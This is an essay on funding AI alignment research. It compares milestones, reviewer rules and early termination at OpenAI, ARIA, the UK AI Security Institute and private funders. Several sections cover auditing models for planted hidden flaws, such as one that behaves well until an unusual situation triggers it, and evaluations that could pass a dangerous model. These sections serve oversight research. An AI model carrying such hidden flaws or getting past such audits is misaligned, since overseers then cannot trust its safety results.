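Researchers also disagree about what the problem is, and a better benchmark won't settle that. The field's best-known deadline shows the difficulty. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team that aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) within four years. OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher roughly as capable as a human one and have it do much of the work. It also committed 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to the effort.

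OpenAI wrote that it had "increasingly useful metrics for progress" but named none. The closest it came to describing a final test was a footnote that defined success as including evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. Outsiders would at least judge the result, but OpenAI didn't specify which outsiders or what would convince them.

Convincing everyone would have been difficult. The blog post *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* praised the commitment of resources, but its author was deeply skeptical of the plan and didn't see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier. A critic like this could still believe the team had worked on the wrong thing even if OpenAI met every internal target.

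In OpenAI's defense, choosing metrics in 2023 might have committed the team to bad ones, and OpenAI said in its announcement that priorities would probably change. Within months, several team members also helped create a useful metric by working with Burns on the paper that introduced PGR. But OpenAI never announced what PGR would count as success.

OpenAI's promise about computing power was the easiest to check. Fortune (2024) reported that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, OpenAI never gave the team the promised 20 percent. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Even this promise had no public schedule, so the company could have said for years that the computing power was still to come. If it had promised equal quarterly shares of 1.25 percentage points, a shortfall would have been obvious at the first review.

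A funder can write milestones even when people disagree about the problem. The funder and the team only need to agree on how to test one claim, and the funder can back people with opposing views through separate projects. It can also ask a critic beforehand what result would change their mind. If no result would, the project won't persuade that critic, and the funder can decide whether the result is still worth having.

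### When a reassuring result is hard to trust

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its own models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low. But their main reason was the models' limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

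If an evaluation would give the same result for a safe model and a dangerous one, passing it is no evidence of safety. One way to test an evaluation is to plant flaws in a model and check whether the evaluation detects them. Milestones based on planted flaws may therefore be more useful than milestones based on another measure of how well ordinary models behave.

That review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. For the other part, on AI systems that speed up AI research, Anthropic shared extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. So even with much better access, and a threshold written down in advance, the reviewers couldn't determine whether the models had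 crossed it.

An alignment milestone should name the person who will judge it. It should also list a few borderline results and state how each would count, because people agree on this much more easily before they know who will benefit.

### What a false pass costs

A method can meet its milestone even though it doesn't work. General Motors discovered the problem with Envia's battery within months because its engineers tested the cells themselves. A bad alignment method could go unnoticed for years, since a model with a hidden flaw may behave well until an unusual situation triggers it. Meanwhile, developers might release models they would otherwise have held back, and funders might stop paying for alternatives.

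Suppose a project costs $2 million. If its method fails the test, the funder loses that money and perhaps a good idea. If a bad method passes, and relying on it has a 2 percent chance of causing $1 billion of damage, the expected loss is another $20 million. These figures are invented, but a funder can use the ratio between the two losses to decide how strict to be. If passing a bad method costs 20 times as much as rejecting a good one, the funder should approve a method only when it is at least 95 percent sure that the method works (20 ÷ 21).

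Passing a test that looks accurate may be weak evidence that a method works. Suppose 20 out of 100 methods work, and a test passes 90 percent of the working methods and 10 percent of the others. It will pass 18 methods that work and 8 that don't, so nearly a third of the passes are false. Requiring a second, independent test would leave about 16 methods that work and, on average, fewer than one that doesn't. But two tests that use the same kind of planted flaw could easily make the same mistakes, so the second test should come from a different laboratory and plant flaws in a different way.

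Strict standards of evidence would also end most early research if funders applied them to every decision. A promising result from a method may justify another year of funding, but a developer should want much stronger evidence before using that method to decide whether a model is safe to release.

### An 18-month project

Suppose a team wants to build a tool that finds hidden flaws by reading a model's internal activity. A funder gives it $1.5 million and pays an outside laboratory, which has no stake in the tool, to run the important tests. The milestones might be:

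| Month | Result due | Negative result that also counts as met |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Publish the claim, the tests and the expected results. Reproduce AuditBench's 35.5 percent for ordinary chat to within 5 points | Evidence that the published figure doesn't reproduce, with the likely cause |
| 6 (go/no-go) | In a blind test by the outside laboratory, find at least 14 of 20 planted flaws and accuse at most 3 of 20 clean models | A complete entry that falls short, with an analysis of every mistake |
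| 9 | Show that an AI auditor finds at least 10 points more flaws with the tool than without it, for the same computing cost | Evidence that the gain is smaller than 10 points, with 95 percent confidence |
| 12 | Predict the tool's success rate on a model four times as large, to within 10 points of what the laboratory then measures | A clear miss, with evidence of what changed in the larger model |
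| 15 | Find a flaw that arose in ordinary training, which the developer knows about and the team does not | Evidence that the tool finds planted flaws in the same model but misses the natural one |
| 18 | Publish instructions from which the laboratory can run the tool and match the team's results to within 5 points | A published account of which results the laboratory couldn't match, and why |

The go/no-go test comes at month 6, when the team has spent about $500,000. It checks the project's main assumption, that the tool works on flaws the team didn't plant. The laboratory should plant the flaws in at least two ways, one of them unfamiliar to the team. It should also withhold the training data and any clean copy of the flawed models. The team gets one submission, so it can't learn the answers by resubmitting.

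A tool that finds 80 percent of such flaws on average and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean models would pass this test about 90 percent of the time. One that finds only half of the flaws, with the same false alarm rate, would pass about 6 percent of the time. Fourteen out of 20 is far below the 99 in 100 that a developer might need, so passing would justify spending the other $1 million on the tool but not relying on it to decide whether to release a model.

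In this plan, the funder judges whether a team has met its milestone separately from whether the project should continue. A team that submits a complete entry at month 6 and finds only six flaws has met its milestone, and the funder should rate it green, but the project should still end or change direction. Separating the two decisions gives the team less reason to hide a bad result. A team that submits nothing, or whose data could support either conclusion, has missed the milestone.

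Clear negative results need a lot of data. AuditBench runs each tool 896 times (16 times on each of 56 models). If every run were independent, a comparison between two tools would have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. But runs on the same model tend to succeed or fail together, and if each model's 16 runs counted as only one, the margin would grow to about 18 points. The team should test the auditor with and without the tool on the same models to reduce noise, and calculate before month 9 how many models it needs.

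If the funder accepts negative results, a team could be tempted to propose a hopeless idea and collect the money when it fails. Before the project starts, the funder can ask a supporter and a skeptic to predict the month 6 result. If both are confident that the tool will fail, the funder probably shouldn't pay for the project.

PGR jumped from 0.23 to 0.97, so some of these milestones may also become too easy before they are due. At each review, the program director should ask whether AI agents could now meet the next milestone in a week. If they could, the team should run the agents and move on to a harder one, keeping the original milestone on record.

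A team working on training methods could follow the same calendar, with hidden datasets in place of planted flaws. It would need to test its method on at least two kinds of task not used in developing it, since the best method in Wen's study did twice as well on mathematics as on coding. A theory team could also meet the program director every quarter, but it should have to deliver results only at months 9 and 18, because requiring a new theorem every three months would mostly produce minor ones.

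## Using discretion and accepting failure in alignment funding

Alignment funders differ widely in how much discretion they give one person. Some follow a panel's decision, while others let one person who is enthusiastic about a project commit over a million dollars.

### Who chooses the projects

The closest copy of ARPA-E in this field is the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency modeled on DARPA. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI program has been running since mid-2024, at first under David Dalrymple. ARIA's selection rules require at least three experts besides the program director to score each full proposal, two of them from outside the agency. These reviewers cannot advance or reject proposals. ARIA expects good proposals to "spike", meaning they are very strong on some criteria and weaker on others. The program director proposes a whole set of projects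 and defends it at a meeting, and the chief executive approves the final choice. According to ARIA (2024), the chief executive also approves which applicants to encourage after the first stage, a concept paper of at most three pages.

ARIA's milestones resemble ARPA-E's, but ARIA requires less reporting. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* required applicants to propose technical milestones and agree on them with ARIA's staff at the start of the work. ARIA describes its quarterly reports as "light touch".

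The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, gives individuals less power. It runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million fund whose partners include ARIA, Anthropic and OpenAI. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability, and whether the team can deliver. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) adds that an application must pass all five. This is a demanding rule for unusual ideas. If a good proposal had a 90 percent chance of passing each test, and the tests were independent, its chance of passing all five would be only 59 percent.

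The UK AI Security Institute gives each shortlisted applicant a "research sponsor", an expert who helps improve the proposal for three or four weeks. It keeps the sponsor off the final panel "to avoid advocacy bias". This excludes the person most likely to champion the proposal, but sponsors also judge the short first-stage applications, where most rejections happen. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, 101 invitations to submit a full proposal, and 60 awards. About 87 percent of applicants were therefore rejected at the first stage, and 41 percent of the rest at the panel stage. The institute pays winners monthly in arrears, after they report on their milestones.

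Private funders rely more on their own staff and advisers. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is probably the largest of them. Its technical AI safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from MATS, a training program for alignment researchers. The team's staff investigate applications, interview outside experts, and write up their findings. MATS says they also pitch neglected projects to people who might carry them out. The experts seem to advise without voting, and the team doesn't seem to publish standard milestones.

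The Survival and Flourishing Fund comes closest to having a formal champion rule. It advises Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, on how to give away his money. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve "recommenders" each estimated how much good additional money would do at each applicant. Tallinn specified how far to defer to each recommender, and software turned these judgments into grant amounts, which he could adjust. The fund designed the method to favor applicants that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund".

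The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest organizations, shows how much this can matter. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, of which $1,561,000 came from a track with only three recommenders. A simulated recommender that averaged all twelve people's estimates gave MIRI nothing. That doesn't prove the average opinion of MIRI was low, since additional money is worth less once someone else has provided the first million. Most of the fund's awards are for general support, so they have no project plan with milestones. Organizations have to apply again each round, and the fund says its recommenders change each time.

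DARPA's program managers, who don't need outside reviewers, have more freedom than ARIA's. The agency's AI Quantified program, which began in 2024, looks for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do. An older DARPA program, HACMS, paid for formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. Some of this software withstood sustained attacks by expert hackers. HACMS influenced Safeguarded AI, and Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now heads ARIA.

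### One proposal with split reviews

Suppose a mathematician asks for £300,000 to study when an AI system would choose to change its own goals. Two reviewers think this is the central problem in alignment. A third thinks the work will have no bearing on real models. The reviewers score the proposal 5, 4 and −3 on a scale from −5 to +5, an average of 2. A rival proposal to improve an existing safety test gets 3, 3 and 4, an average of 3.3.

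The ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* uses this scale. The ARM Fund, a smaller funder of work on AI risk, approves a grant if its average score passes a threshold of probably 2.5 to 3. It would therefore fund the safety test and reject the mathematician, even though it says it wants to bet on projects that will probably fail but could achieve a great deal. Other funders might decide differently:

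| Funder | What would happen to the mathematician |
|---|---|
| ARM Fund | Rejected, because the average is too low |
| Alignment Project | Rejected if the panel agrees that the work isn't actionable |
| ARIA | Funded if the program director is convinced and the chief executive approves |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Probably funded if one recommender with enough influence is enthusiastic |

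Averaging scores does more damage when reviewers belong to rival schools of thought. Suppose 60 percent of reviewers belong to the largest school and 15 percent to the smallest. Each reviewer gives a 4 to proposals from their own school and a 0 to all others, and the funder picks three reviewers at random.

| Proposal from | Chance of an average above 2.5 | Chance that at least one reviewer gives it a 4 |
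|---|---|---|
| Largest school | 65% | 94% |
| Smallest school | 6% | 39% |

The largest school has four times as many reviewers as the smallest. Its proposals are about 11 times as likely to pass when reviewers' scores are averaged, but only 2.4 times as likely under a champion rule. Real reviewers favor their own school less than this, but the effect should be in the same direction. The funder couldn't afford to approve every proposal with a champion, so someone would still have to choose among them, as ARPA-E's program directors do.

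### A small field

The main objection to giving alignment funders this discretion is that the people who would use it know each other. Two of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's six main-track recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI. Their track supplied only $46,000 of MIRI's money, and the fund's usual rules stop recommenders from backing an organization with which they have a conflict of interest. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists the head of Redwood Research, an alignment organization, among the advisers who guide the program's direction. Nora Ammann, who now directs Safeguarded AI, founded Principles of Intelligence, for which the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1 million in 2025. These cases show how hard it would be to find knowledgeable people without ties to the applicants, though none of them suggests that anyone acted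 improperly.

ARIA handles conflicts of interest by hiding the affected proposals from the program director and having another director lead the review. This works well against favoritism, but ARIA's other directors mostly work on unrelated subjects, so the replacement may have to rely heavily on the reviewers. As at ARPA-E, recusal doesn't address a director's loyalty to their own ideas. Dalrymple spent five years developing a mathematical approach to AI safety, and could hardly have been neutral about a proposal arguing that the approach was hopeless.

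The shortage of qualified directors may be less serious. In 2025, ARPA-E had about $26 million a year in project money for each program director. At that ratio, Coefficient Giving would need about six directors for its $150 million, or two new ones a year if each served three years. The field can probably spare two senior people a year. But each would have to stop doing research, and a funder would want them from different schools.

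Slow feedback is a harder problem. If a director funds a theory about AI systems far more capable than today's, nobody may know for a decade whether it was a good choice. Until then, people will judge the director by reputation, which in a small field means the opinion of a few colleagues. Directors might fund what those colleagues already respect, which would defeat the purpose of giving directors discretion.

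A bad alignment project can also do more harm than a failed battery. The ARM Fund tries to screen out work that might speed up AI development or make a dangerous system look safe. A champion rule is poorly suited to this because the most optimistic person decides. If each of six recommenders independently has a 10 percent chance of missing the danger in a harmful proposal, there is a 47 percent chance that at least one will back it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets recommenders publicly object to a recommendation. It marked two of its 2025 recommendations this way but still listed both. It would be safer to let a champion overrule doubts about whether a project will work, but not about whether it is dangerous.

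### ARIA changes its plan

Discretion also applies after a program starts, and Safeguarded AI has changed a great deal. Dalrymple planned it in three parts: mathematical tools, specialized machine learning systems to use those tools, and applications such as managing power grids. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency set aside £18 million, nearly a third of the budget, for one nonprofit to develop the machine learning. It funded up to five teams to write full proposals over three and a half months.

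ARIA then canceled the competition shortly before applications closed. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple had told colleagues that the agency would probably select none of the applicants. General-purpose AI models were improving faster than expected, and would soon have many of the abilities the winning team was supposed to develop. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realized this was an option, but quickly agreed, as did the chief executive.

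ARIA later also dropped a planned second call for applications in physical systems. It let the existing projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few of the best. Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser. Ammann had been the program's technical specialist and had taken part in the decision to stop the competition, so the handover was easier than most at ARPA-E, where the new director may never have worked on the program.

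*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan from May 2026, moved the £18 million into mathematical tools that help AI agents write software and prove it correct. The tools will first be used in cybersecurity. Teams in the current call will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will try to break what they build. ARIA reviews applications every quarter and may decide to fund none of them. The whole program is due to finish at the end of 2027.

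The cancellation looks like a good decision. ARIA avoided paying £18 million for abilities that AI companies were about to provide, and it didn't stop any project already under way. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program that would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks, which suggests that Dalrymple's forecast was right. The main downside was that teams spent up to 17.5 team-months on proposals that ARIA never judged.

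But the program's purpose also changed. It originally aimed to build consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's actions against mathematical safety limits. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, and wants to make society more resilient instead, starting with software that is harder to attack. This may well be more useful, but secure software doesn't make an AI system pursue what its users intend. A donor who cares specifically about alignment should agree with the director beforehand on how far the program may depart from its original goal.

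### DeepMind and sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers changed direction because of their own experiments. They had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, small neural networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" out of many thousands. They hoped each feature would match a concept people recognize, such as deception, so that they could read what a model was representing.

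In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, which tested whether sparse autoencoders helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The researchers compared a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, with a detector that used a small number of the autoencoder's features. They had hoped that the second detector would cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because it would have to rely on the concept of harm rather than on accidental patterns in the training examples.

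Instead, the linear probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts, where the detector built from features did clearly worse. Training the autoencoders on chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The team gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders and moved on to other methods, but said the autoencoders might still be useful for some purposes.

Other researchers partly agreed. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had reported a month earlier that sparse autoencoders gave no consistent advantage over simpler methods on more than 100 datasets. Peng, Movva and colleagues replied in June 2025 that such tests measured the wrong thing. A linear probe needs labeled examples, so it works only for concepts that researchers already know to look for. Sparse autoencoders might be better at finding concepts that nobody has thought of. An auditor searching for an unknown flaw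 needs to do this, and some of the teams that found the planted flaw in Marks and colleagues' 2025 audit had used sparse autoencoders. DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2, a large new collection of sparse autoencoders for other researchers, in December 2025.

The DeepMind team compared its favored method, sparse autoencoders, with a simpler alternative on a task where it could check the answers, and then acted on the result, as a good go/no-go milestone would require. But its members' salaries didn't depend on sparse autoencoders. A university team with a three-year award to improve them would have had a strong reason not to run the comparison.

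The replies also show the danger of ending an approach after one kind of test. If a single funder had supported all work on sparse autoencoders and stopped in March 2025, researchers might never have found out whether sparse autoencoders help with unknown flaws. When several organizations fund a field independently, one can withdraw while others continue.

### Ending awards early

The best argument for ending alignment projects early is that AI changes quickly. ARIA published its original plan in early 2024 and gave up the machine learning part less than two years later. A team with a three-year award to do that work would have had more than a year left to build something ARIA no longer needed. New models can also make a project easier, or replace the system it studies.

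A funder can get much of the same benefit from shorter awards. The Alignment Project recommends 6 to 24 months. A one-year award ends soon enough that the funder rarely needs to terminate it, and the researchers know the end date in advance. However, researchers on short awards spend more time applying for money and may avoid questions that take longer than a year to answer.

The strongest argument against termination is the effect on young researchers. A professor who loses one of five grants still has a job, but an independent researcher with one grant loses their whole income, and may leave the field or, if they are abroad, the country. People in that position have good reason to propose something safe. Some of the Alignment Project's terms add to the pressure. If a team can't complete its project, the institute may stop the funding or ask for part of the money back "unless valid reasons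 are provided". The institute doesn't specify whether discovering that the idea is wrong counts as a valid reason. It should say that it does, because otherwise a team has a reason to keep working on an idea it no longer believes in.

A funder can treat people well when it ends a project early and still save money. The Alignment Project's average award is about £450,000. Suppose each project lasts 18 months, at £25,000 a month, and the institute ends six of the 60 after six months. That would save £1.8 million. Giving each of the six teams three more months of funding to write up its results and find other work would cost £450,000, a quarter of the savings. The remaining £1.35 million would pay for three new projects.

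A funder can also redirect a team instead of ending its award, as ARPA-E often does. The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes redirection simpler by giving general support. It recommended $258,000 for research led by John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, without tying the money to one method. General support suits a field where the best question may change within months, but it makes it harder to tell whether someone has failed. The funder therefore has to judge the person's work as a whole at renewal.

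### When the funder changes its mind

Private donors don't have to justify failed grants to Congress, and Tallinn can raise his spending when he sees good opportunities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million in 2025 but recommended $34.3 million. The track that backed MIRI had an estimated budget of $2 million to $4 million but recommended $14 million because its three advisers were enthusiastic. A public agency could hardly exceed its budget by that much for the same reason.

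The same freedom lets a donor leave a field quickly. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning closed on February 7, 2026. Less than three weeks later, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the fund behind the call and would probably support fewer projects than planned. It also closed a call on AI governance in January and moved staff from processing applications to looking for important gaps themselves. It expected to spend more on AI governance overall, but a researcher whose idea doesn't fit one of those gaps now has fewer ways to apply.

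Public funders are not always steadier. When the British government announced the Alignment Project's first awards on February 20, the UK AI Security Institute said the next round would open in the summer. The institute now writes that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expects to offer other academic grants. Researchers who had planned around the summer round lost months.

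For an individual grantee, a donor losing interest may therefore be a greater risk than missing a milestone. A donor can reduce this risk by committing each project's full cost at the start, as ARPA-E does, and by giving a year's notice before ending its funding for a subject. Federal awardees also have a right to written reasons when an agency ends their award. Private grantees generally have only the rights in their contract, so a donor who wants people to take risks should include similar rights in the grant agreement.

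Private donors also have no auditor to ask what happened to failed projects. Some people in the field publish their failures anyway. DeepMind's team did, and *Lessons from a failed ambitious alignment program*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is another example. But DeepMind's result only reflected badly on a research method, and a company that found a flaw in the safety training of a model it was selling would have more reason to keep quiet. Funders could hold back the last 5 percent of a grant until the team publishes its results, good or bad, with an exception for details that would help someone misuse AI.

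### Safeguards

Each objection to discretion has a partial answer:

| Problem | Safeguard | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The director favors friends | Recusal, with an outside expert to advise the replacement | The replacement usually knows less |
| One school gets all the money | Three or four directors from different schools, each with a separate budget | They may still share assumptions |
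| An enthusiast backs something harmful | Two other directors can block a project by describing the harm in writing | Cautious directors may see harm everywhere |
| Nobody knows whether a director chose well | Recorded reasons, with a forecast of what each project will find in its first year | A good forecaster may still choose unimportant projects |
| Termination ruins a career | Three months of funding, and a chance to propose a new approach | Less money for new projects |

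Having several independent directors probably helps the most, because it addresses both favoritism and narrow taste. If each of four directors independently has a 30 percent chance of recognizing a sound but unfamiliar idea, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one will. Four directors who trained at the same two organizations would do worse, so a funder should look for people who disagree with each other in print.

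A funder could also support a random sample of the proposals its directors reject, to learn whether they choose well. The Alignment Project turned down 41 full proposals in its first round. Funding ten of them at the average award would cost £4.5 million, a sixth of the fund. Suppose about 40 percent of projects produce something other researchers use. With 60 chosen projects and ten rejected ones, the funder would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference in success rates only if it were at least about 47 percentage points. After five rounds, it could detect a difference of about 21 points, but the sample would have cost £22.5 million.

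That is too much for most alignment funders, so several would have to pool their results. An easier method is to follow rejected applicants who find money elsewhere, as GAO did for ARPA-E in 2012. Alignment has enough separate funders for this to work, and it takes little more than a yearly email. The comparison would be biased, because another funder had already selected those applicants. But if many of them did excellent work, the first funder would know its directors were missing something and could reread the old proposals to find out what.
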